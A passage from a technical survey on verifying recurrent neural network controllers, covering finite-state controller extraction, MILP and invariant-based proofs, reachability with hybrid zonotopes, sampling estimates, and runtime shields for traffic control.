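With the number of actions as the base of the logarithm, H is 0 when the controller always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. If the average over the critical pairs is above a threshold, 0.5 in their example, the network probably hasn't learned what to do there and gets more training data. If it is below the threshold, the choice is deliberate but wrong, and the loop adds memory. (The outline in the 2020 paper has this rule the wrong way round, but its later sections and the 2021 article agree on it.)

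The new training data starts from the critical states. In the 2021 version, a linear program also adjusts the teacher in those states. For each observation, it finds the action probabilities that maximise the chance of success in the worst state that could have produced that observation, so the teacher takes some account of what the agent cannot see.

If the robot's specification required 0.97 instead of 0.9, the critical pair would include the first junction with node B, where success is impossible. The controller always turns right there, so the entropy is zero and the loop would add memory. The extra memory could not help, because the sensor reading after the first turn is the same whether or not the wheels spun, and no controller can do better than 0.95. The loop would run until it reached its limit on memory or retraining. Carr and colleagues describe the method as sound but not complete,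 meaning that the probability it reports for a controller is correct, but if it fails to find a good controller, one may still exist.

### Results against POMDP solvers

In the Navigation benchmark, an agent that sees only nearby cells must cross a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. In Slippery, the agent must keep travelling between two places without a collision, and it sometimes slips sideways when it moves. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining on each problem and compared the result with PRISM-POMDP, a formal-methods solver. The limits were 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds.

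| Problem and grid width | States listed | PRISM-POMDP | Time | Extracted controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 1,035 s | 0.92 | 160 s |
| Navigation, 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | – | 0.95 | 312 s |
| Navigation, 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | – | 0.98 | 8,173 s |
| Navigation, 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | – | 0.97 | 61,350 s |
| Slippery, 4 | 460 | 0.90 | 5 s | 0.80 | 180 s |
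| Slippery, 5 | 730 | 0.93 | 83 s | 0.89 | 213 s |

The values are probabilities of satisfying the specification. The method does scale better, although the article's "millions of states" seems to count more than the POMDP's states. The article's formula for the number of states, the grid width to the fourth power, gives 810,000 for the largest Navigation problem solved. At width 40 the method ran out of time, mainly because building and checking the chain took too long.

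The 2020 paper's claim that its controllers come within 2% of the optimum holds only for some problems. In the seven-row version of Maze, where the aim is to reach the goal in few steps, the extracted controller scores 13.29, 10% worse than the 12.04 scored by SolvePOMDP, a solver from the planning community. In a RockSample problem with five rocks, the extracted controller earns a reward of 15.00 and the solver 19.23, presumably because the teacher was weak. For Navigation on a grid of width 10, one of the two papers lists 0.90 and the other 0.85, with the same running time.

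Learning the memory structure helped on larger problems. An earlier method by Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) also trained an RNN but used a memory structure that the designer fixed by hand. On a grid of width 25, where the agent cannot see its position, the handcrafted controller took an average of 531 steps to reach the goal, while the extracted controller took 35.

The main addition of the 2021 article is to combine the POMDP with an automaton for the specification before generating training data, so that the data also records how much of the task is done. On Slippery, this raised the result from 0.80 to 0.85 at width 4. At width 10, it left the result at 0.98 and more than doubled the running time.

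A verified controller can still be unsafe. One with a verified success probability of 0.97 on Navigation fails in 3% of runs, and verification only ensures that this figure is exact for the given model.

### The certificate belongs to the controller

Carr and colleagues say that the guarantees do not carry over directly to the RNN. Two hidden states with the same code can lead to different actions in the original network, and the extraction uses only a sample of the possible histories. Small differences can also build up, because each hidden state depends on the previous one.

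In the junction example, suppose rounding maps the network's hidden state after the first turn to node B, where the controller always turns right. Without rounding, the network might turn right only nine times in ten. It would then reach the dock with probability at most 0.86 and violate the specification that the controller satisfies.

Small differences between the network and the controller can add up over a long run. Suppose that, after any history, the probabilities they give to any set of actions differ by at most ε. Over T steps, their chances of success differ by at most T · ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a certified success probability of 0.98 for the controller guarantees only 0.88 for the network. In practice ε is unknown, because measuring the difference on sampled histories does not bound it on the others.

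The obvious solution is to deploy the finite-state controller, which is only a pair of tables, and use the network only to find it. Anyone who needs to deploy the network itself, perhaps because it performs better, has to verify it without extracting a controller.

The certificate also depends on the exact transition probabilities, whereas a belief-support shield needs to know only which transitions are possible. If the robot's tyres wear down and its wheels spin on 15% of left turns, the same controller succeeds with probability 0.85 and no longer meets the specification. Once someone has measured the new spin probability, rechecking the controller may be quick. On Navigation at width 5, verification took 2 of the 312 seconds, and training took two thirds.

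### Why rounding the hidden state scales badly

Rounding each entry of a hidden state with d entries to one of three values gives 3^d possible combinations, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ for a modest 32 entries. The compression step reduces d to a smaller B, but the maximum number of codes still triples each time B increases by one. It is 6,561 for B = 8 and about 43 million for B = 16.

Most codes never occur, so the controllers are far smaller. The largest in the 2020 paper has 16 nodes. But rounding treats every entry alike, whether or not it affects the agent's actions, so it can split one useful memory into many codes. Each extra node needs its own entries in both tables, which leaves fewer samples for each entry. Carr and colleagues found that with little training data, controllers with more memory made more arbitrary choices. More nodes also make the chain larger. On Navigation at width 5, it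 has 33,357 states with a two-node handcrafted controller and 133,413 with eight nodes.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) presents Lexpop, a system that avoids this growth by ignoring the hidden state during extraction. Lexpop trains an LSTM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and records over a million steps of observations and actions. It then uses one of two methods to build a controller that reproduces the recorded behaviour.

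The first uses Alergia, an existing algorithm that arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose futures are statistically indistinguishable. The designer cannot easily control how many nodes remain. The second, which Hudák and colleagues call SIG, trains a new network to imitate the LSTM. Its memory is a choice among N nodes, with N set in advance. A hard choice would block the training signal, so during training the network computes a soft one:

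y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

Here p holds a score for each node, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. As training lowers τ, y approaches a choice of a single node. Each score added to p adds one node, whereas each number added to a rounded code triples the number of possible nodes.

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading POMDP solver, and gave SAYNT 30 minutes per problem. The SIG controllers had three nodes each. Higher values are better, and all except those for rocks-16 are probabilities of reaching a target:

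| Model | States | SAYNT | LSTM, simulated | SIG controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Extraction reduced performance only slightly, which strengthens the case for deploying the controller. But three nodes were enough, which suggests that these benchmarks require little memory, and the loss could be larger on tasks that require more. There is no direct comparison with the earlier loop because Hudák and colleagues could not get the 2021 method to run.

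### One controller for a set of possible environments

A designer may not know which environment the controller will face but may be able to list the candidates. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hidden-model POMDP for this case, a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. One of them is the real environment, and the agent isn't told which. A controller's robust value is its lowest value across the set. If the robot's wheels might spin on 5%, 10% or 15% of left turns, the two-node controller has a robust value of 0.85.

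Memory can also help by recording clues about which environment the agent is in. In an example from Galesloot and colleagues, an obstacle is in one of three locations, and the agent can detect only whether it is in its own row. For each controller optimised for a single location, there is another location where it hits the obstacle at least once on average. A two-node controller optimised for all three locations uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is and hits it with a probability of at most about 2%.

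The robust version of Lexpop finds such controllers by repeating four steps:

1. Train the LSTM on a small collection of environments from the set.
2. Extract a finite-state controller.
3. Use PAYNT, a verification tool, to find the environment in the whole set where this controller does worst.
4. Add that environment to the collection and continue training.

The most recently added environment gets the largest share of the simulations, and the older ones keep smaller shares so that the network doesn't forget them. When Hudák and colleagues added random environments instead of the worst ones on a drone model, training became unstable, and the controller's robust value fell far below the network's results in simulation.

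They compared the outcome with RFPG, the method of Galesloot and colleagues, which adjusts the controller's tables directly without a neural network. Each method had an hour. The table gives average robust values, with higher again better:

| Model | Possible environments | States | RFPG | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
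| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

RFPG did better than Lexpop on the small model and much worse on the large ones. The last two rows somewhat overstate Lexpop's advantage, because RFPG's calculations were so slow there that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single memory node. Needing that restriction is still a fair sign that RFPG scales badly.

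Extraction also loses more performance in this setting. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. A network with continuous memory that was trained to imitate the original matched its performance, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the controller's limited number of nodes. As an RNN gets better at telling environments apart, a small controller may retain less of that ability.

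The guarantee is an exact lower bound on the extracted controller's value in every listed environment. It does not cover the LSTM or unlisted environments. It also assumes that the environment stays the same throughout a run. Galesloot and colleagues state that the worst case is fixed at the start, in contrast to robust models that let the environment change at every step, which can make a controller too cautious.

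A controller with a perfect robust value can therefore still fail if the environment changes during a run. Suppose either all left turns or all right turns in a building are blocked, and a sign at the entrance shows which. A controller that stores the sign's message in one of two nodes succeeds with certainty in both environments. If the blockage switches sides halfway through, the controller keeps following the stored message and drives into the blockage. To cover this case, the designer has to anticipate the switch and model it, for instance with a copy of the states for each side and transitions between the copies. This doubles the state space for a single kind of change.

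## Verifying the recurrent network itself

If the deployed controller is the RNN itself rather than a finite-state copy, the proof must be about the network's own weights. A shield can treat the network as a black box, but this proof has to account for every unit and for how the environment responds to each action. Exact methods do this by solving constraints or by propagating whole sets of states through the network. A newer method samples hidden states, and its result has a margin of error.

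### Unrolling the network into constraints

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues knew of no earlier method for verifying systems based on recurrent networks when they wrote *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). Their networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). The hidden state follows hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ), where W and V are matrices of learned weights.

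The verifier by Akintunde and colleagues first unrolls the recurrent network. It makes one copy of the recurrent layer per time step and feeds each copy's output into the next. The result is a feed-forward network that takes the whole observation sequence as input. The researchers show that this network gives the same output as the original on every sequence of the chosen length.

A ReLU outputs 0 when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. If every unit's setting were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and a linear program could check the specification. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) instead represents each setting by a binary variable, and a solver searches over the settings. The verifier adds linear constraints for the environment and for a violation of the specification. Any solution describes a run that violates the specification, so if there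 is none, no run violates it within the time limit.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of steps. A network with 64 ReLUs, run for 50 steps, unrolls to 3,200 units, which have up to 2³²⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁶³) on/off patterns. A solver can rule out many patterns at once, so it never tries them all, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially. The unrolled network also needs extra units, not counted in the 3,200, to hold later observations until the step that uses them.

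*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids building the unrolled network. It uses constraints to describe the possible hidden states at step t in terms of those at step t − 1, which takes fewer variables. It also lets an action have several possible outcomes, whereas the 2019 method allowed only one. But each time step still adds binary variables.

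### Cheap bounds before exact constraints

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, try a cheap calculation first and use the MILP only if that fails. They explain both with a tiny network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a single memory value z that starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

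The task is to prove that z is at most 2 after a given number of steps. Bound propagation, which takes little computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1, and the upper bound on z rises by 1 per step. After two steps the bound is 2, which proves the property. After three steps it is 3, so the method returns "unknown".

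That bound allows y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0. But y₁ is 1 only if x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, in which case y₂ is also 1. Since y₁ never exceeds y₂, z stays at 0 forever. The MILP keeps the connection between the two values, so it can prove the property at step three.

The bounds that take little compute still help there because they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second ReLU is therefore always on, and the solver doesn't need a binary variable for it. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

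They compared the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in wind. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units, the same 64 units as in the example above. The property was that the craft's tilt is below π/30 after a given number of steps, and each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Bounds, splitting and MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
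| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | over the limit | 93 s | 73 s |
| 8 | over the limit | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | over the limit | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Unrolling is obsolete. At nine and ten steps, the new method was about two to four times as fast as the recursive MILP across all three tilt limits tested, which is less than the order of magnitude that the paper claims for longer horizons. Bound propagation alone gave no conclusive result beyond step three.

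Between steps 5 and 10, the new method's running time grew by about 50% per step. A crude extrapolation from that rate puts a 50-step proof at around 180 years, so the method is far from verifying a whole landing. In tests with two and four agents that had to reach landmarks, running time again grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and Hosseini and colleagues stopped at nine steps.

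No method is likely to be fast in every case. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite an earlier result that checking time-limited CTL properties is PSPACE-hard even for agents without memory. CTL is a relative of LTL that covers branching futures. No one knows of an efficient algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem.

### Properties without a time limit

Most safety specifications have no time limit. For example, a drone must never hit the building, however long it flies. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent agent meets such a specification. RNNs with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program, so predicting whether one will ever produce a certain output can be as hard as predicting whether a program will ever halt. A verifier must therefore sometimes return "unknown" for these specifications. Adding a time limit makes the problem decidable,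 at least in principle.

The main tool for such properties is an invariant, a set of pairs of environment and hidden states that contains every possible starting pair and that no step can leave. If every pair in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. In the tiny network, "z = 0" is an invariant. It holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, it holds at the next because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. One check covers all time steps, so the computation required no longer depends on the horizon.

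Finding an invariant is the difficult part. It must be large enough that no step leaves it and small enough to exclude every unsafe state, and the check must be precise enough to confirm it. Bound propagation would reject "z is at most 2" as an invariant of the tiny network because its bounds allow z to rise from 2 to 3.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a method that automatically infers invariants for the network, which reduces a recurrent verification problem to simpler, non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than the best method at the time. The method verifies the network without modeling an environment that responds to its outputs.

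Hosseini and Lomuscio extended the idea to the full loop of network and environment. They start with a set C of safe environment states and compute every action the agent might take after any history of observations from C. If each of these actions keeps the environment in C when taken from any state in C, an environment that starts in C never leaves it. A failed check doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe, because the check combines every state with every action. Suppose a cart's controller pushes right only when the cart is near the left end of its track. The check would also include a push to the right at the right end, which the controller would never make.

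Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and adds whatever the next step can reach until nothing new appears. The other starts with all conceivable states and applies the system's dynamics repeatedly until only safe states are left. They tested both on Cart Pole, in which a controller balances a pole upright on a moving cart. The pole's angle must stay within a given bound, and the cart within one unit of the centre. Every run starts with the cart at the centre and the pole vertical.

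For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved the property for all time in 5 to 12 seconds. For a single layer of 16 units, it refuted the property just as quickly. For a single layer of 32, it found an invariant for the tightest angle, π/40, in 41 seconds but hit the 10,000-second limit for two of the three looser angles. The π/40 proof also covers the looser angles, because a pole that stays within π/40 stays within them too. Running time evidently depends a lot on how the search proceeds.

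Invariants cannot refute every claim that something good eventually happens, such as a pendulum reaching its upright position. To refute such claims, Hosseini and colleagues also look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden state without having reached the goal, and can therefore repeat forever.

The printed algorithm checks a weaker condition. It reports a lasso if some combination is reachable at two different steps, even if a different run reaches it each time. Suppose a cart starts in cell 1 or cell 2, moves one cell to the right at every step, and must reach cell 4. Cell 2 is reachable at the start and after one step. If the controller's hidden state is the same both times, the algorithm reports a lasso, although every run reaches cell 4. This flaw can cause false alarms but not false proofs that the goal is always reached.

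### When these proofs stop applying

The controllers in these experiments were plain recurrent ReLU networks. An LSTM or GRU multiplies its gate values by its memory contents, and linear constraints cannot express that product exactly, even with binary variables. Hosseini and colleagues state that their formulation can accommodate LSTMs, presumably through approximation, but they do not test one.

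Hosseini and colleagues also had to approximate the environments, because the simulators use trigonometric functions, which the verifier replaces with piecewise-linear ones. They consider this insignificant because the approximation can be made arbitrarily close. But a proof that uses a particular approximation applies to the real dynamics only if the model also allows for the remaining error, for example by adding a small range of possible outcomes to every step.

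Retraining invalidates the proof because it changes the weights in the constraints. An engineer could test whether the old invariant works for the new weights. This would be quicker than searching for a new invariant, but the old one may not work. Shields have a clear advantage here because the same shield works before and after retraining.

As with a worst-case shield, the proof still holds under any change in the environment that the model allows, such as a gust within the lander's modelled wind range. The 2019 method does not tolerate such changes, because its environment allows only one outcome per action.

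### Sets of states, forwards and backwards

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute forward and backward reachable sets. A forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in after t steps from a given set of starting states. A backward reachable set contains every starting state from which the system ends up in a given target set. If the target set is unsafe, the backward set contains the starting states that lead to an unsafe state.

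The choice of shape determines how accurate such sets can be. Boxes are simple but lose connections between variables, as bound propagation did in the tiny network. Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes, sets of the form

{ c + Gξ + Hβ : each ξᵢ in [−1, 1], each βⱼ either −1 or 1, Aξ + Bβ = b }

The vector c is the centre. The continuous variables ξ stretch the set along the columns of G, the binary variables β shift it along the columns of H, and the equation restricts which values the variables can take together. In one dimension, with c = 0, G = 1, H = 3 and no equation, the set is two separate intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. With n binary variables, a hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2ⁿ such pieces.

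A ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces, flat for inputs up to 0 and rising diagonally above 0, so one binary variable can select the piece. Only units whose input can have either sign, for example by ranging from −1 to 1, need this variable. Zhang and Xu call these units unstable.

At each step, an RNN combines its previous hidden state with a new input, and both depend on the same starting state. Calculating the set of hidden states separately from the set of inputs would pair hidden states from one run with inputs from another. Zhang and Xu keep the equations that the two sets share, so each pair comes from a single run.

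They also store each later state xₜ together with the starting state x₁ that led to it, so the pairs can be used to trace states forward or backward. Suppose a system starts between 0 and 10 and its state at step five is max(0, x₁ − 3). Selecting the pairs with x₁ between 4 and 5 gives later states between 1 and 2. If states between 6 and 7 are unsafe, selecting the pairs with those later states shows that the system reaches them from starts between 9 and 10.

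### A limit on the binary variables

The number of unstable units grows with the size of the network, the number of steps and the size of the starting set. To keep the calculation manageable, Zhang and Xu let the user set a limit on the binary variables. Units beyond this limit get a coarser description, in which the filled triangle between the ends and the bend of the graph replaces the graph itself. If the unit's input ranges from α to β, with α negative and β positive, the triangle has area

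−αβ / 2

An input range from −1 to 1 gives an area of 0.5, while a range from −0.1 to 2 gives 0.1. The method ranks all unstable units by this area, across every layer and time step, and assigns its binary variables to those with the largest areas. The resulting sets always contain the true ones. They shrink as the limit on binary variables rises and become exact once every unstable unit has one.

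The system avoids the unsafe region for T steps if none of the enlarged forward sets up to step T touches that region, or if none of the region's enlarged backward sets touches the starting states. Either test may fail for a safe system if the sets are too coarse, but with exact sets each gives a definite answer. The forward test usually takes less computation because it can begin from the small starting set instead of the whole domain. The backward test is more useful after a failure because it identifies the starting states that lead to a violation.

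Both examples are small. In the first, a ten-unit RNN approximates a simple moving object together with its controller, and the forward set at step five shrinks as the limit on binary variables rises. In the second, an RNN with four memory units approximates two carts with springs and dampers, and another with eight imitates a conventional controller. The state has four components, the position and velocity of each cart, and the time step is 0.1 seconds. Steps two to five have 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable units respectively, so nine binary variables make every set exact. Zhang and Xu compare a limit of nine with a limit of two. They give no running times and leave computational efficiency to future work.

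### A proof about a learned plant

In both examples, the plant (the physical system under control) is modeled by an RNN trained on data, so the certificate applies to two connected networks. Zhang and Xu give no bound on the difference between the learned cart models and the real carts, so the reachable sets might not contain the real carts' states.

Even a small difference can matter over a few steps. Suppose the learned plant is off by at most 0.01 per step, and each step multiplies the error carried over from earlier steps by at most 1.5. From step one to step five there are four transitions, after which the error can reach

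0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³) ≈ 0.08

The unsafe region in the cart example extends only 0.04 to either side of the second cart's equilibrium position. A proof about the real carts would have to enlarge this region by the possible error before checking it.

Zhang and Xu's example gives some reason for caution. They compute starting states from which the system reaches the unsafe region at step five. The first cart starts at least 1 unit from equilibrium and ends within 0.1 of it, so it covers at least 0.9 units in 0.4 seconds. Its average speed is therefore at least 2.25, though its speed is at most 0.5 at the start and 0.12 at the end. A strong push followed by equally strong braking could produce this motion, but so could an inaccurate learned model of the plant.

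Retraining the controller invalidates the sets, because the calculation uses its weights. Any change in the carts' physics, such as a heavier load, also invalidates them, even if the change is small, because the learned plant includes no disturbances. A change in requirements is easier to handle if the set of pairs covers the whole domain, since a newly declared unsafe region then only requires a new selection from the existing pairs.

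### Estimating the share of bad histories

A worst-case method can also flag a hidden state that no real history would produce. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) aim to count only feasible histories, those the trained agent can have when it reaches a given environment state. They ask what share of the corresponding hidden states makes the network choose a bad action. A verdict of "unsafe" would not distinguish a network that fails after one history in a million from one that fails after half of them.

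Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Their proof considers a single time step with a fixed observation, so the RNN amounts to a feed-forward network whose only input is the hidden state. Earlier work had shown how to build a feed-forward network that flags exactly those inputs that solve a given formula. Measuring the share of flagged inputs therefore amounts to counting the formula's solutions. The problem is hard even for one step, without having to work out which histories are feasible.

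Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share by sampling:

1. While the agent trains, record pairs of environment states and hidden states.
2. Train a classifier on these pairs to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. For the state of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of them and count the bad actions.

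### How many samples the estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an estimate from random samples is likely to be from the truth. If p is the true share and p̂ is the share among n independent samples, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more below δ, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.01, this gives ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it is the same for 4 memory units or 4,000.

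RNN-ProVe needs more samples than that because its classifier can also be wrong. The theorem applies the same formula twice, once to the policy's actions and once to the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, and adds the classifier's measured error rate to the total. Suppose the total error must still be at most 0.01 and the classifier is 99.97% accurate. Subtracting the classifier's error rate of 0.0003 and splitting the rest evenly leaves 0.00485 for each use of the formula. With a failure probability of 0.005 each, this requires about 127,000 accepted hidden states and as many held-out examples.

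The experiments agree with this calculation. On the smallest grid, a million random draws produced 127,359 accepted hidden states, and Marzari and Marchesini report an error bound of 1.0% at 99% confidence. (Their worked example in the text prints ln(2000) where the formula gives ln(4000), but the sample size they state, about 10,362, is close to the correct one.)

Rare failures take many more samples to measure. An error margin of one in 100,000 would need about 26 billion samples for the policy's actions alone. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge this limitation.

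### What the estimates show

They tested GRU controllers on two tasks. In the navigation task, an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells crosses a grid with obstacles, and a bad action is one that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing task, two agents must push a box together, and a bad action is failing to push when in position. The values are averages over ten trained policies per task:

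| Task | GRU size | Naive sampling | RNN-ProVe | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% | ±1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% | ±2.12 |

Naive sampling leaves out the classifier and tests the network on random hidden states, most of which never occur. Including the classifier clearly changes the result. The most useful finding is the 13% on the middle grid, because the policies had performed well in training and their average reward did not reveal the problem.

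In the last three rows, the error bound is larger than the estimate. On the largest grid, the true share could be anything from zero to 3.4%. The box-pushing values are for the worse of the two agents, but the task fails if either agent fails, which may happen up to twice as often. Every value is for a single decision. An agent with a 1% chance of a bad action at each of 100 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of taking at least one.

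RNN-ProVe's sampling took less than a tenth of a second in every case. An existing method based on linear bounds, which Marzari and Marchesini adapted for comparison, took about 18 minutes on the middle grid and exceeded its 45-minute limit on the largest. The two methods agreed closely where both finished, but they used the same classifier, so their agreement doesn't show that it was right. The only independent check was on the smallest grid, where an exact list of feasible hidden states gave 1.44% instead of 1.43%.

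The formal guarantee also doesn't quite match the reported percentages, because the theorem concerns bad hidden states as a share of the entire hidden-state space, while the percentages are shares of the samples the classifier accepted. On the smallest grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of samples, so the reported 1.42% corresponds to 0.18% of the space.

Measuring feasible hidden states by volume has a deeper problem. The test environments have finitely many observations and actions, so a network that starts from a fixed hidden state can reach only countably many hidden states, which have a total volume of zero. A random draw will almost never hit one exactly, so the accepted samples must be hidden states that resemble the recorded ones. The percentages are still a fair guide to the policy's behaviour if it acts alike on similar hidden states, but the error bound doesn't cover that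 assumption. The percentages also don't measure how often the agent goes wrong in operation, because frequent and rare hidden states count equally.

### New weights and unfamiliar histories

Retraining the network makes an RNN-ProVe estimate obsolete. With new weights, the same history produces a different hidden state, so a new estimate requires collecting new pairs and training a new classifier. Repeating the sampling then takes almost no time.

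A change in the environment is more dangerous because the procedure would not reveal it. Marzari and Marchesini note that their certificates depend on how well training covered the feasible histories. They do not test a changed environment, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. New dynamics can produce histories absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier may reject the resulting hidden states as infeasible. The estimate would then omit the situations created by the change, but its error bound would stay the same.

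The corridor with the pit shows how this can happen. On a dry floor, a robot that goes right from cell 1 and reads "clear" must be in cell 2, so its next move to the left always produces the reading "wall". On an oily floor, the robot can slide from cell 1 to cell 3, and a move to the left then produces "clear" again. No training run contained this sequence, so a classifier trained on the dry floor would probably reject the hidden state that follows, and RNN-ProVe would then never test what the network does next.

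A worst-case proof that allows every hidden state within some bounds might happen to cover one that arises only after the environment changes, because it includes states whether or not a real history could produce them. Including unreachable states also causes the proof's false alarms. RNN-ProVe gets tighter estimates by assuming that histories in operation will resemble those in training, which is the assumption most likely to fail when the environment changes.

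## Recomputing the shield at runtime: traffic control

When the environment changes, engineers have to redo any proof about a network's weights using the new model. Shields are simpler to update, because an engineer can correct the model and compute a new shield without changing the network. This works only once the model is right, so later methods estimate the corrections automatically while the system runs.

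### A new shield for an old network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the model by hand. They worked with continuous systems such as a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Their method first searches for a short program that chooses nearly the same actions as the trained network but avoids unsafe states. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, it found

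action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A program this simple is much easier to verify than the network. A solver looks for a polynomial E(η, ω) that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an invariant. During operation, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program chooses the action for that step.

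The first specification allowed the pendulum to swing up to 90 degrees either way. Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit to 30 degrees, set a similar limit on the pendulum's velocity, and computed a new program and invariant for the same network. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone broke the new limits 41 times. The new shield prevented every violation by overriding 414 of the five million actions.

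They also changed the physics, and in one case added an obstacle. The failures and overrides are again totals over 1,000 runs:

| Change | Failures without a shield | Time to compute the shield | Overridden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

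Training a network of this size took at least 1,500 seconds, so computing a new shield was clearly faster than retraining. But Zhu and colleagues did not run the old shields in the new environments, so the table does not show how many of these failures they would have allowed. The abstract's claim that safety holds even in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments" also goes too far, because someone has to supply the new environment's equations.

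The networks were feedforward, with two hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 units, and chose each action from the current state alone. The same kind of shield could work with a recurrent network, but the program would probably imitate it less closely, since an RNN can choose different actions in the same state.

### A junction as a Markov decision process

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) let the software correct the model during operation. Their shield sits between a traffic-light controller and the lights of one junction. At every step it either passes on the controller's command or replaces it, so it is a post-shield.

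Each state of the model has the form (n, s, e, w, ctr), where n, s, e and w are the numbers of cars waiting on the north, south, east and west roads, and ctr is the controller's current command, either green for north–south or green for east–west. The only actions in this MDP are the shield's choices between those two settings. Car arrivals and the controller's next command are random. If each queue can change by at most one car per step, each state-action pair has 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible successors.

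Queues have no upper limit, so this MDP has infinitely many states. To make it finite, Pranger and colleagues set a cut-off for each road and treat all longer queues as having that length. With a cut-off of 3, queues of 3 and 30 cars are the same state.

The shield has two costs to weigh against each other. The performance cost is the imbalance between the two directions:

c₁ = | max(n, s) − max(e, w) |

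The interference cost c₂ is a constant that the shield pays whenever it changes the controller's command. A model checker then finds the policy with the lowest long-run average of

γ · c₁ + (1 − γ) · c₂

where the second term counts only in steps with an override. In the experiments γ was 0.5. With queues of 5, 10, 3 and 7 cars, c₁ is 10 − 7 = 3. If c₂ is 5, that step costs 1.5 without an override and 4 with one. An override is worthwhile only if it reduces the imbalance enough over the following steps.

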